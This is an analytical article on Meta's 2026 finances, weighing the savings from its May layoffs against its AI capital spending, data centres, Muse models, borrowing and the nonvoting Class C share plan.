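Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is the first of Meta's giant AI data centres. *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's October launch post for its most capable models, describes Prometheus as "gigawatt-scale" and says Meta trained them there. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, or the average electricity use of 800,000 American homes.

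Hyperion, in rural Louisiana, is meant to be bigger. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that it could grow to five gigawatts over several years. That October, Meta put the cost of developing the site at about $27 billion, which covered the buildings and the power, cooling and network connections but not the servers. Outside investors agreed to fund most of that, so the cost of a Meta data centre can differ considerably from the capex in Meta's accounts.

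### How the forecast grew

Meta revised its capex forecast for 2026 three times.

| Date of forecast | Capex forecast for 2026 | Midpoint | Capex in the quarter just reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | $115–135 billion | $125 billion | $22.1 billion |
| 29 April | $125–145 billion | $135 billion | $19.8 billion |
| 29 July | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion | $31.1 billion |
| 21 October | $135–145 billion | $140 billion | $34.9 billion |

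The largest change, an added $10 billion, came on 29 April, six days after the memo. Meta (2026) attributed it to higher component prices and, "to a lesser extent", extra data-centre costs for capacity it would need in later years. If component prices were the larger cause, more than half of the increase went to paying more for equipment Meta had already planned to buy, and added no computing power.

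Li also told investors that "we have continued to underestimate our compute needs". *Meta wants to spend more even after it lost $80 billion* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented this as the reason for the increase. The written forecast ranks the causes, so it is a better guide to why the 2026 figure went up in April. But Li's remark may matter more for later years, because even if component prices fall again, a company that keeps finding new uses for computing power will keep buying more.

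In July, Meta (2026) raised the bottom of the range by $5 billion without giving a reason. It did the same in October (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The top stayed at $145 billion from April onwards. *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year* (Hong, 2026) pointed out that this was more than any country's military budget except those of the United States, China and Russia.

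Most of the spending came after the layoffs. Meta spent $85.8 billion on capex in the first nine months of the year, less than a quarter of it in the three months before the memo. It would have to spend about $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than in the third, to reach the bottom of its October range, and $59 billion to reach the top. The lower figure is more than two-thirds of its capex for all of 2025.

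### What about 2027?

In October, Meta declined to give a specific capex forecast for 2027. It said it would keep investing heavily in both its core business and newer AI projects, and that it expected strong revenue growth, according to *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经). Meta added that it had enough computing capacity to move it between the core business, new products and model training, so even Meta may not know in advance how much of a new data centre will go to its AI lab.

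Analysts were less reticent. In July they expected capex of $210–215 billion in 2027 and perhaps $265 billion in 2028, according to *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网 (CFi). The 2027 figure is far above the 2026 forecast, but Meta could reach it without further acceleration, by keeping up the pace its own forecast implies for the end of 2026. That pace is $49 billion to $59 billion a quarter, or about $197 billion to $237 billion over a full year.

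Meta has also signed contracts that will make it hard to slow its spending. Its October filing disclosed about $825 billion of future spending commitments, up from about $700 billion in July, according to *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界). About $121 billion of this falls due in 2027, up from the $82 billion disclosed for that year in July. The commitments include capex, but also rented cloud computing, electricity and the manufacture of smart glasses.

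### The Muse models

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April. By 2 September it had reached Muse Spark 1.3, the fourth version in five months. The strongest variant, which only Meta's partners could use at first, came third on the Intelligence Index, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis compiles the index from many separate tests.

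Meta launched two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. In the third-quarter results from Meta (2026), Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", which suggests he didn't consider the Spark models frontier models, whatever their ranking. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the index at launch, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Chen (2026) in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*.

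In January, Meta had fallen behind and had nothing new to show. By October, its best model was close to the top of a respected ranking, though rivals have since released stronger models and it has probably slipped a few places. A lab has to keep spending to stay near the front, which is one reason the capex forecasts don't fall after a good model comes out.

In November, Meta added a small, cheap model called Muse Ember. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that it matched Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, at about a third of the cost, 14 cents for each task in the index against 41 cents. Its main weakness was knowledge. It got only 21% of factual questions right, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. Muse Wonder scored 8 points higher than Ember overall but cost $6.95 a task, about fifty times as much. (Artificial Analysis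 revises its index, so these scores can't be compared with those from earlier months.)

Those costs help to explain what the data centres are for, since a model uses computing power for every answer it gives as well as for its training. If each of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps every day gave Muse Ember one task a day at 14 cents, the bill would be about $510 million a day, or $186 billion a year. With Muse Wonder, it would be about $25 billion a day. The true cost to Meta would be much lower, since most people ask for easier things than the tasks in the index and Meta doesn't pay its own list prices. But giving billions of people a capable AI, mostly for free, still requires either a vast number of servers or much cheaper models, and Meta is pursuing both.

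So far the audience is much smaller. The main product is a personal agent, also called Muse, which can shop for people and work with their email and calendars. On the October call transcribed by Meta (2026), Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up in its first month and a half, and about 25% of them used it on any given day. He said that was more than twice the level Threads started at. Muse therefore had roughly 2.5 million users a day, fewer than one in a thousand of the people who use Meta's apps.

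More than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200. If that lasts, Meta should be able to earn money from it through advertising or a share of the sales. Meta also charges software developers $4 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they send to Muse Wonder, whereas it let others download its earlier Llama models for free.

### Is the spending paying off?

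"Our investments are paying off", Zuckerberg said in October. The best evidence is Meta's advertising revenue, which rose 33% from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026 and 27% in the second. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) gives the third-quarter increase as 26%. These are high rates for a company that was already taking in nearly $200 billion a year from ads.

AI can raise advertising revenue in two ways. Better recommendations keep people in the apps for longer, so Meta can show them more ads. Better targeting makes each ad more likely to lead to a sale, so advertisers will pay more for it. Both the number of ads and their price went up in 2026:

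| | Ads shown | Average price per ad | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | up 12% | up 9% | up 22% |
| First quarter of 2026 | up 19% | up 12% | up 33% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | up 14% | up 12% | up 28% |

Meta's price per ad rose, as you'd expect if the ads were working better, even though showing many more ads would normally lower the price of each. Americans were also spending 30% more time watching Reels, Meta's short videos, according to MarketBeat's account of the January call. Sharma and Kyal (2026), writing for S&P Global in August, credited AI with improving both engagement and ad targeting. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Matt Britzman, an analyst at the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, thought few companies showed as clearly as Meta how heavy spending could pay off in the main business.

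Meta made the same case in late October, saying its AI investments had already brought returns through engagement, ad performance and monetization, according to *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). Meta was planning to raise money for AI from investors at the time, so it had a strong incentive to sound confident.

These growth figures don't isolate the effect of AI, though. Advertisers also spend more when the economy is strong, and exchange rates added about four percentage points to the first quarter's growth. Measuring AI's effect properly would mean giving one random group of users the new system and another the old one over the same weeks, then comparing what advertisers earned from each.

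By a rough estimate, the acceleration added nearly $10 billion to Meta's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue was $181.7 billion, up from $141.1 billion a year earlier. If it had grown at 22%, as in 2025, it would have reached about $172 billion. Exchange rates accounted for perhaps a quarter of the difference. The estimate understates what AI has done for Meta, because AI was surely responsible for some of the 22% as well. But $10 billion is small compared with the $85.8 billion of capex over the same nine months, and growth slowed during the year while capex climbed.

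The more serious doubt is which kind of AI is earning the money. Meta had used AI to rank posts and ads for years before it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. Deutsche Bank's analysts argued in July that generative AI, which produces text and images, still showed little sign of bringing in extra money on Instagram and Facebook, CFi reported. If they're right, the advertising results support more spending on ranking systems but give little reason to spend tens of billions on frontier models.

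The revenue figures fit that view. Meta's total revenue in the second quarter was $13.3 billion higher than a year earlier, and advertising supplied $12.8 billion of the increase. Other revenue from its apps, including paid messages on WhatsApp, was only $1.0 billion in the quarter. Muse Wonder and the Muse agent weren't out yet, so they may change this. Zuckerberg's plan to build language models into the feeds could also erase the distinction between the two kinds of AI, but by October there was little evidence of this. EconoTimes reported that Muse models had lowered the cost of processing content in offline evaluations, which test a system without showing it to users.

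Investors have wavered over Meta's AI spending. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) described Meta as already under pressure in January to justify it. Meta's shares fell in April after it raised its capital spending forecast, while shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose more than 9% even though Alphabet had raised its own forecast at the same time. Alphabet rents computing power to other businesses, so its investors can see customers paying directly for the new data centres, while Meta's have to trust that better AI is what sells the ads. In October, Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading even though it had again raised the low end of its spending forecast. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, quoted by Gerut, still found that investors wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for them.

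Meta's 2026 results can't show whether the equipment it bought that year was worth the money, because equipment earns nothing until it is running. The year's advertising growth came largely from computers bought in 2025 or earlier, and much of the equipment bought in 2026 won't start to produce returns until 2027.

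## How much did the layoffs save, set against the AI spending?

If a Meta employee costs about $400,000 a year, cutting 8,000 jobs would save $3.2 billion a year. That would cover about 2% to 3% of the capital spending Meta forecast in January for 2026.

Meta did not tell investors how much the layoffs would save. When Squali asked about the 10% cut in April, Li gave no dollar amount, according to Meta's transcript. On the July call (Meta, 2026), she gave the cost of the severance but not the savings. The estimate therefore has to start with the cost per employee, and readers who doubt the $400,000 figure can substitute another.

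### What does an employee cost?

Share-based pay is the easiest part to work out. Meta recorded an expense of $20.4 billion for it in 2025 and had 78,865 employees at the end of the year, which comes to about $259,000 per employee.

That $259,000 average is probably too high for the people who lost their jobs, because it includes the AI researchers whose huge pay packages Reuters had reported, and the layoffs largely spared their teams. A package of $200 million over four years comes to $50 million a year, and a hundred people with such packages would account for $63,000 of the average.

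Salaries are harder to estimate because Meta doesn't publish a payroll total, but the severance figures allow a rough calculation. Meta recorded $1.18 billion of severance for the May layoffs, or about $147,500 for each of the 8,000 people laid off. The American package gave someone with five years at Meta 26 weeks of base pay and 18 months of health cover. If that package was typical and the health cover cost $30,000, the remaining $117,500 was 26 weeks of pay, which implies a salary of $235,000 a year.

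The true figure could well be lower. If Meta also counted the two months of notice pay as severance, the same money would cover about 35 weeks of pay, and the implied salary would drop to roughly $175,000. Employees outside the United States had different terms, so this is only a rough check.

A salary of around $200,000 plus a little less than the average amount in shares would come to $400,000 to $450,000. Bonuses, payroll taxes and office space would add to that. The calculations below use $400,000, half in salary and half in shares. That may be slightly low, and a higher figure would better support Meta's claim that the layoffs offset its investments.

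### Eight thousand jobs

The middle of the January capex forecast was $125 billion, which was $52.8 billion more than Meta spent in 2025. Here is how the savings compare at different costs per employee:

| Yearly cost per employee | Saving from 8,000 jobs | Share of $125 billion of capex | Share of the $52.8 billion rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | 2.6% | 6.1% |
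| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | 3.2% | 7.6% |
| $600,000 | $4.8 billion | 3.8% | 9.1% |

No plausible cost per employee brings the saving close to Meta's capital spending. For the saving to cover just the increase in that spending over 2025, each of the 8,000 people laid off would have had to cost Meta $6.6 million a year.

Meta could not have covered the increase in its capital spending even by laying off everyone. At $400,000 per employee, its workforce at the end of 2025 cost about $32 billion a year, or about 60% of the increase.

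By October, Meta had raised the midpoint of its capital spending forecast to $140 billion, or about $384 million a day. A full year of savings from the layoffs would pay for a little over eight days of spending at that rate. The $10 billion Meta added to the forecast in April equaled about three years of savings.

Both the savings and the capex continue after 2026, so it is fair to compare a single year of each. But the savings stay about the same while the capex grows. If Meta spends the $210–215 billion that analysts expected for 2027, the savings from the layoffs will cover about 1.5% of it.

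The $3.2 billion a year saved by the layoffs is also small beside Meta's other costs. Reality Labs lost $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Meta, and at that rate it loses as much in ten weeks as the layoffs save in a year.

### The 6,000 roles Meta didn't fill

Meta also closed about 6,000 open roles. At $400,000 each, they would have cost another $2.4 billion a year. Adding that to the savings from the layoffs gives $5.6 billion, or 4.5% of the midpoint of the January capex guidance and just under 11% of the rise in capex.

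Cancelling open roles is a weaker kind of saving, because Meta wasn't yet spending the money. The amount saved depends on how many of those roles Meta would have filled, and how soon. It might have left some empty for months, or failed to find people for them. Some were presumably meant to replace employees who had left, so filling them would have kept the payroll steady.

Actual headcount is a better guide to how much the payroll shrank. Meta had about 12,100 fewer employees in September than in December, counting the smaller rounds of layoffs and the people it didn't replace. At $400,000 per employee, the reduction comes to $4.8 billion a year. This total overlaps with both the May layoffs and the closed roles, so it shouldn't be added to either. It is probably the highest figure the record supports for what Meta stopped paying, and it equals 3.9% of the January capex midpoint.

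### How much did Meta save in 2026?

Meta saved much less in 2026, because the layoffs came almost five months into the year and most of the laid-off Americans stayed on the payroll for another two months. If pay stopped at the beginning of August on average, Meta saved five months of pay in 2026, or about $1.3 billion.

Severance cost Meta $1.18 billion, so the net saving for the year was about $150 million, roughly what the company spends on capex in ten hours.

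The net figure for 2026 is so small that whether the layoffs saved money depends on the cost per employee. At $354,000 per employee, the savings equal the severance. At $300,000, the layoffs added about $180 million to Meta's 2026 costs, and at $500,000 they saved about $490 million.

The $1.18 billion may include notice pay. If so, Meta had already charged those two months of wages as severance, and its ordinary pay expense began to fall on 20 May. The savings for the year would then be about $2.0 billion and the net saving about $800 million, still less than 1% of the year's capex.

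Meta probably spent more cash on the layoffs in 2026 than it saved. Half of each employee's assumed cost was in shares, so five months without 8,000 people saved only about $670 million in salaries. Severance is mostly cash, although some of the health cover runs into 2027. The layoffs should have paid for themselves by mid-December in profit terms, and by the spring of 2027 in cash terms.

The layoffs still earn Meta a good return, since it recovers their $1.18 billion cost within a year and then saves over $3 billion every year. But almost all of the benefit comes after 2026, so the May layoffs did little to help pay for the servers Meta was buying that year.

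### A fairer comparison

Comparing pay with capex is a bit unfair to Li. If she meant that the layoffs would help hold down expenses, the savings should be compared with depreciation.

Meta reported $12.4 billion of depreciation and amortisation in the first half of 2026, up 50%, or $4.1 billion, from $8.2 billion a year earlier. If the 8,000 people laid off had been gone by 1 January, Meta would have saved $1.6 billion on them over the same six months, or 39% of the increase.

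So the same layoffs that offset 6% of the rise in capex could offset almost two-fifths of the rise in depreciation.

Meta's depreciation was $5.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, $6.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.4 billion in the second. It had therefore grown by about $900 million in two quarters, while the layoffs save $800 million a quarter. In effect, cutting a tenth of the workforce offset a little less than six months of growth in depreciation.

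Depreciation will almost certainly grow faster, because most of the 2026 equipment wasn't in the figures yet. The value of Meta's property and equipment, after depreciation, rose from $176.4 billion to $225.7 billion in the first half of the year. If Meta spends $140 billion on capex in 2026, half of it on servers that last 5.5 years and half on buildings and other things that last 25, that spending will add about $15.5 billion a year to depreciation once everything is running. The savings from the layoffs would cover a fifth of that, and Meta will then have 2027's equipment to depreciate as well.

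Depreciation is also only one part of what AI infrastructure costs, alongside running costs and rented cloud computing. The midpoint of Meta's January forecast for total expenses was $47.8 billion above the 2025 figure. A full year of savings from the layoffs equals just under 7% of that increase, about the same as its share of the rise in capex. The savings look like a large offset only when compared with depreciation alone.

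### The pay of the new AI staff

Meanwhile, Meta was spending more on the people it wanted to keep or hire. In October 2025, well before the layoffs, it had warned investors that expenses would grow much faster in 2026. Fortune's *Meta revenue soars but so do AI expenses* (2025) put infrastructure first among the causes, followed by pay, "notably for all that pricey AI talent".

The January forecast had the same order. Meta attributed the rise in pay to new hires in AI and other priority areas, and to a full year of pay for employees who joined during 2025.

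In April, Li still listed infrastructure first among Meta's rising costs. In July, discussing the second quarter, she listed pay first, according to Meta, followed by infrastructure, legal costs and the fees Meta pays for other companies' AI models. Severance was part of the reason, but she said that even without it, pay grew because of technical hires over the past year, "particularly AI talent".

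The accounts for the first half, from Meta, show how large this was:

| Cause of higher expenses, first half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| More pay in shares | $4.7 billion |
| More depreciation and amortisation | $4.1 billion |
| Legal charges in the second quarter | $2.4 billion |
| Severance for the May layoffs | $1.2 billion |
| Everything else, including salaries, cloud computing and electricity | $11.2 billion |
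| **Total increase over the first half of 2025** | **$23.6 billion** |

Share-based pay rose by more than depreciation did. Its increase over six months was also larger than the $3.2 billion the layoffs save in a year, including salaries. Only about half of that saving is share-based pay, so the layoffs should reduce Meta's share-based pay by about $800 million every six months, or about a sixth of the increase.

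Not all of the $4.7 billion went to AI researchers, since Meta also gives new shares to existing employees. Still, Li's explanation leaves little doubt about the main cause, and the size of the largest pay packages makes it believable. One researcher paid $50 million a year costs as much as 125 employees paid $400,000 each, and 64 such researchers would use up the whole saving from the May layoffs.

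The number of people Meta pays on that scale isn't public, and most of its AI hires surely earn far less. But surprisingly few people paid that much would be enough to offset the layoffs' effect on the total wage bill. In April, Zuckerberg described Meta's costs to employees as a choice between computing and people, though the company was spending much more on both in the first half of 2026.

The AI fees that Li mentioned also reduce the savings. AI companies charge by the token, so Meta's bill rises as its employees and products use their models more. Li didn't say how much Meta pays. If much of it goes to coding tools, as seems likely, Meta is spending part of what it saved by laying off engineers on software for those who remain.

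### Was the saving already in the forecast?

A company that expects to save a lot of money on pay might be expected to lower its forecast for expenses. Meta didn't:

| Date | Forecast for 2026 total expenses | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | $162–169 billion | first forecast |
| 29 April | $162–169 billion | none |
| 29 July | $165–169 billion | bottom raised to include $2.4 billion of legal charges |

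One possible explanation is that Meta was already counting on cutting thousands of jobs when it gave its first forecast in January. But the earliest report of the plan came in mid-March, when executives still hadn't decided how many jobs to cut.

A more mundane explanation is that the savings in 2026 were too small to matter. The layoffs would reduce the year's expenses by $150 million to $800 million after severance. The closed roles might have saved another $800 million, assuming Meta would have filled them at a steady pace between May and December. The total is $1.0–1.6 billion, compared with a forecast range $7 billion wide. Li almost certainly included the layoffs in her April forecast, but savings of that size would not have given her a reason to change the range.

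The July change is little help in estimating what the layoffs saved. Meta attributed it to the legal charges alone and left the top of the range unchanged, so it no longer expected its other expenses to reach the old maximum. Lower spending on pay, slower hiring or a late data centre opening could each be part of the reason.

### Did the saving show up in the results?

The third quarter was the first in which most of the 8,000 laid-off employees were off the payroll for at least part of it. Meta reported expenses of $51.6 billion for the quarter, up 68% from a year earlier. These included a $9.9 billion charge for its settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health, which is as much as the layoffs save in three years.

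Without that charge, expenses were $41.7 billion, up 36%. In the second quarter, expenses without legal charges and severance had risen 42%, so growth slowed just after the layoffs.

The layoffs can explain only a small part of the slowdown in expense growth. Two months without 8,000 employees saves about $530 million, which would lower the growth rate by less than two percentage points. A more likely cause is that expenses were already high in the third quarter of 2025, the quarter used for comparison. Meta had hired many of its expensive AI researchers that summer, and its expenses rose by $3.6 billion between the second and third quarters. The third quarters of 2025 and 2026 therefore both included some of those researchers' pay.

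Meta's expenses for the first nine months of 2026 came to $127.1 billion. To stay within its July forecast, Meta could have spent no more than $41.9 billion in the fourth quarter, barely more than it spent in the third quarter excluding the settlement. In 2025, expenses rose by $4.4 billion from the third quarter to the fourth. If they rose by the same amount in 2026 from the third-quarter figure without the settlement, the year's total would be about $173 billion, and the settlement would account for all of the excess over the forecast.

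On that assumption, Meta's expenses for the year would be about $160 billion, excluding the settlement, the $2.4 billion of legal charges and the severance. That is around $2 billion below the bottom of its January forecast, and it is the closest thing to a visible saving in the accounts. The layoffs and closed roles could explain more than half of the difference. But this estimate depends on a guess about the fourth quarter, and an error of a few percent in that guess would eliminate the difference.

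### The promise about profit

A billion dollars could matter a great deal to whether Meta meets its operating income target for 2026. In July, Meta was still promising investors more than the $83.3 billion it made in 2025. It had made $54.6 billion by the end of September, so it would need another $28.6 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with the $24.7 billion it made in the same quarter of 2025.

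Xinhua reported that Meta forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $73–76 billion. If expenses, leaving out the settlement, again rose by $4.4 billion from the third quarter, they would be about $46.2 billion. Meta would then need revenue of $74.8 billion to keep its promise, slightly above the middle of its forecast. Because that is so close, the $800 million that the layoffs save each quarter could determine whether Meta keeps the promise.

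Over the whole year, however, the layoffs did less to help Meta keep its promise than that suggests, because severance reduced the same year's profit. Meta reported second-quarter operating income 8% lower than a year earlier, and severance accounted for almost six of those eight percentage points. Closing the 6,000 unfilled roles required no severance, so it may have raised 2026 profit as much as the layoffs did, or more.

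Legal costs could still far exceed the savings from the layoffs. Gerut reported that, hours before Meta published its third-quarter results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal. The penalty equals almost eight years of savings from the layoffs, and Meta would probably miss its target if it had to charge even a tenth of the penalty against 2026 profit.

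## How did Meta pay for the rest?

Advertisers paid for most of the rest. Between January and September 2026, Meta's operations brought in $96.9 billion of cash after wages, electricity and other running costs. Capex in that period was $85.8 billion, so the cash from operations covered all of it and left about $11 billion. At $3.2 billion a year, the layoffs would take about 30 years to save as much as operations brought in during those nine months.

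The spare cash ran out as the year went on:

| Period | Cash from operations | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $115.8 billion | $43.6 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $32.2 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $31.9 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $32.8 billion | minus $2.1 billion |

Cash from operations hardly changed from quarter to quarter in 2026, but free cash flow fell because capex rose from $19.8 billion in the first quarter to $34.9 billion in the third. The first-half figures come from Meta, and the third-quarter figures come from *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares* (Riley, 2026).

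In the third quarter, cash from operations was 9% above the $30.0 billion that Meta (2025) reported a year earlier, while revenue was up 26%. A larger share of revenue was being spent on pay, cloud computing and electricity. The settlement with the state attorneys general probably explains little of the difference in growth because, according to Gerut, Meta will pay it over the next decade.

Lower taxes helped. Meta paid $2.0 billion of income tax in the first half of 2026, down from $5.5 billion a year earlier. That $3.5 billion reduction is more than the layoffs save in a full year. A US law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment from taxable income immediately, so buying servers probably lowered Meta's tax bill.

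The advertising business is also paying for AI products that lose money. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that the Muse agent takes a lot of computing power to run, but that "the strength of our core business" would let Meta expand it before it became profitable.

Advertising won't cover all of Meta's capital spending in the fourth quarter. Meta's forecast implies capex of $49–59 billion for the quarter. If cash from operations again grows by 9%, it will come to just under $40 billion, and Meta will need another $10–20 billion from other sources. The layoffs save about $400 million in cash a quarter, since half of the assumed pay was in shares.

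### Borrowing more and buying back less

Meta's long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $58.7 billion a year later and $83.7 billion at the end of June 2026. It borrowed $24.9 billion of that in the second quarter of 2026, the same quarter as the layoffs. That is almost eight times what the layoffs save in a year.

Meta didn't need all of this money immediately. Its cash and marketable securities rose by about $9 billion during the quarter, to $90.3 billion, more than its long-term debt. By the end of September they had fallen to $82.5 billion, according to *Meta第三季度净利润98.60亿美元同比增264% 设立C类股资助AI开发* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

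Meta has added $55 billion of debt since the end of 2024. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, that debt costs about $2.7 billion a year, slightly less than the layoffs would save in annual payroll.

Meta also stopped buying back its own shares. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company spent about $26 billion on buybacks in 2025, then made none for four quarters in a row. Stopping them frees about eight times as much cash a year as the layoffs do.

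The lack of buybacks dilutes shareholders' stakes, because buybacks had offset the new shares that Meta gives its employees. Share-based pay was $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and without buybacks the number of shares has started to grow. The average for the second quarter was 1% higher than a year earlier.

Meta kept paying its dividend of about $1.35 billion a quarter. Suspending it would have saved $5.4 billion a year, considerably more than cutting 8,000 jobs. But shareholders usually take a dividend cut as a sign of trouble, whereas Meta's shares had tended to rise when it announced layoffs.

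### Data centres with other owners

Meta can also have outside investors pay for most of a data centre. In a deal it announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the joint venture that owns the Hyperion site, and Meta kept 20%. Each side agreed to pay its share of the $27 billion development cost, so the funds' share is about $21.6 billion, equal to nearly seven years of payroll savings.

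Meta rents the site from the venture on an initial four-year lease, with options to extend. Accounting rules require a company to record a liability for the rent it has committed to pay, so a short lease keeps that liability small. The buildings, and any money the venture borrows to construct them, stay off Meta's balance sheet.

Meta still carries much of the risk, because it promised to compensate the owners under certain conditions if it leaves in the first 16 years and the site has lost value. It also must pay rent, which counts toward total expenses. The arrangement therefore lets Meta spend less cash during construction but reduces its operating income later. Renting cloud computing from other companies has a similar effect.

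Reality Labs, the headset division, contributed much less. Gerut reported in October that Meta would move some of the division's investment into AI. Meta now expects Reality Labs to lose $18–19 billion in 2026, according to 凤凰网, compared with $19.2 billion in 2025. The loss would be $0.2–1.2 billion smaller, which is less than the layoffs save in a year. Some of that reduction presumably comes from the jobs Meta cut in the division in January.

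### Shares without votes

In late 2025 Meta decided that it would need outside capital for AI, Gerut reported. By May 2026, the month of the layoffs, management was showing the board forecasts in which Meta had to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, possibly starting as early as that autumn (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*).

If Meta's cash from operations comes to about $136 billion in 2026 and grows by a fifth in 2027, it would have about $164 billion to cover the $210–215 billion of capex that analysts expect for 2027. Despite its profits, Meta would be around $50 billion short in that year alone, before paying any dividends. A year of payroll savings, even counting the part that Meta would have paid in shares, would cover about 6% of that shortfall.

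Selling new shares is one way to raise so much, but it would have weakened Zuckerberg's control. He owns about 13.4% of Meta but has 60.6% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and publicly traded shares carry one. He told a committee of independent directors that he wouldn't support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. After eight months and 33 meetings, he and the committee settled on Class C shares, which carry no votes.

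On 19 January 2027, Meta is due to give its shareholders one Class C share for each share they own. This works like a two-for-one stock split and raises no money. Meta will raise money only when it sells additional Class C shares to investors, so the plan paid for none of the 2026 spending. Hoffman (2026) pointed out in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that Meta can also use the shares to buy companies and recruit AI researchers.

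In its filing, Meta gave competition for capital as a reason to raise funds now. The committee named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies raising money for AI, and wanted Meta to secure funds "before competitors saturate various funding options". It also said Meta had enough capital for its current needs.

Meta had another reason besides AI for the new shares. California was about to vote on a tax on billionaires' wealth, and *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) reported that it could cost him $12 billion. If he sold ordinary stock to pay it, his share of the votes could fall to about 53% or lower, Meta warned in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). The new Class C shares let him sell some stock and keep his votes. *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta’s board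 to stay in California* (Barrett, 2026) reported that he agreed in return to stay in the state for eight years.

Some shareholders sued within a week to block the plan. In *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, Dina (2026) quotes them as saying that "Zuckerberg has always been fixated with his control". They have a point that the new class of shares is meant to protect that control. Gerut reported the filing's estimate that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority. Meta did need capital, but it could have met that need for years without the new class.

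Share sales on that scale would raise far more than the layoffs save. Meta was worth about $1.8 trillion at its closing price on 21 October, so selling new shares worth 0.2% of the company would raise about $3.6 billion, slightly more than the layoffs save in a year.

### Why would a company this profitable cut jobs?

Meta had larger sources of cash than layoffs, but most of them do nothing for operating income:

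| Source | Amount | Years of payroll savings | Effect on operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| New debt, first half of 2026 | $24.9 billion | 8 | none, because interest is subtracted afterwards |
| No buybacks, compared with 2025 | $26 billion a year | 8 | none |
| Outside share of Hyperion | $21.6 billion | 7 | lower later, because of rent |
| Smaller loss at Reality Labs in 2026 | $0.2–1.2 billion | less than half | higher |
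| May layoffs | $3.2 billion a year | 1 | higher, once severance is out of the way |

A company can borrow $25 billion to buy servers, but only more revenue or lower expenses will raise its operating income. Job cuts lower expenses, which is the best explanation for why Meta made them while holding more than $80 billion in cash and securities.

In January, Meta (2026) told investors that it expected operating income to be higher in 2026 than in 2025, when it was $83.3 billion, despite "the meaningful step up in infrastructure investment". With total expenses of $162–169 billion, that would require revenue of at least $245–252 billion, or 22% to 26% more than in 2025. Revenue grew by 22% in 2025, so the same growth in 2026 wouldn't be enough if expenses came in near the top of the range.

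Zuckerberg told employees in April that spending more on computing left less for people. Cash wasn't much of a limit on total spending, since Meta borrowed $24.9 billion that same quarter, but the promise to keep operating income above a floor would be one. After making that promise, Meta had to offset any extra infrastructure expense with faster revenue growth or lower expenses elsewhere, and pay was the next largest cause of rising costs.

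The timing fits less well, because severance used up most of what the layoffs saved in 2026 and left little to add to that year's profit. The layoffs make more sense as preparation for 2027, when Meta gets the full $3.2 billion in savings and its depreciation is far higher.

### Did Meta keep its promise about profit?

Meta earned $54.6 billion in operating income from January to September 2026, 7% less than in the same months of 2025. That was after $12.3 billion in legal costs, which included $2.4 billion in the second quarter and the $9.9 billion settlement in the third. Without those costs, operating income would have risen 14% to $66.9 billion.

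Even so, Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left as operating income, was shrinking. It had been between 40% and 48% before the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), but fell to 31% in that quarter and 20% in the next. Without the settlement, the third-quarter margin would still have been only 35%, based on Xinhua's figure for operating income.

In October, Meta changed the promise. It still expected operating income to exceed the 2025 figure, but now excluding the third-quarter legal charge, 凤凰网 reported. It also raised its forecast for total expenses to $175–179 billion. Combined with its revenue forecast, that gives the following range for the full year:

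| | Operating income in 2026 | Compared with $83.3 billion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $75.7–82.7 billion | lower throughout |
| Without the third-quarter legal charge | $85.6–92.6 billion | higher throughout |

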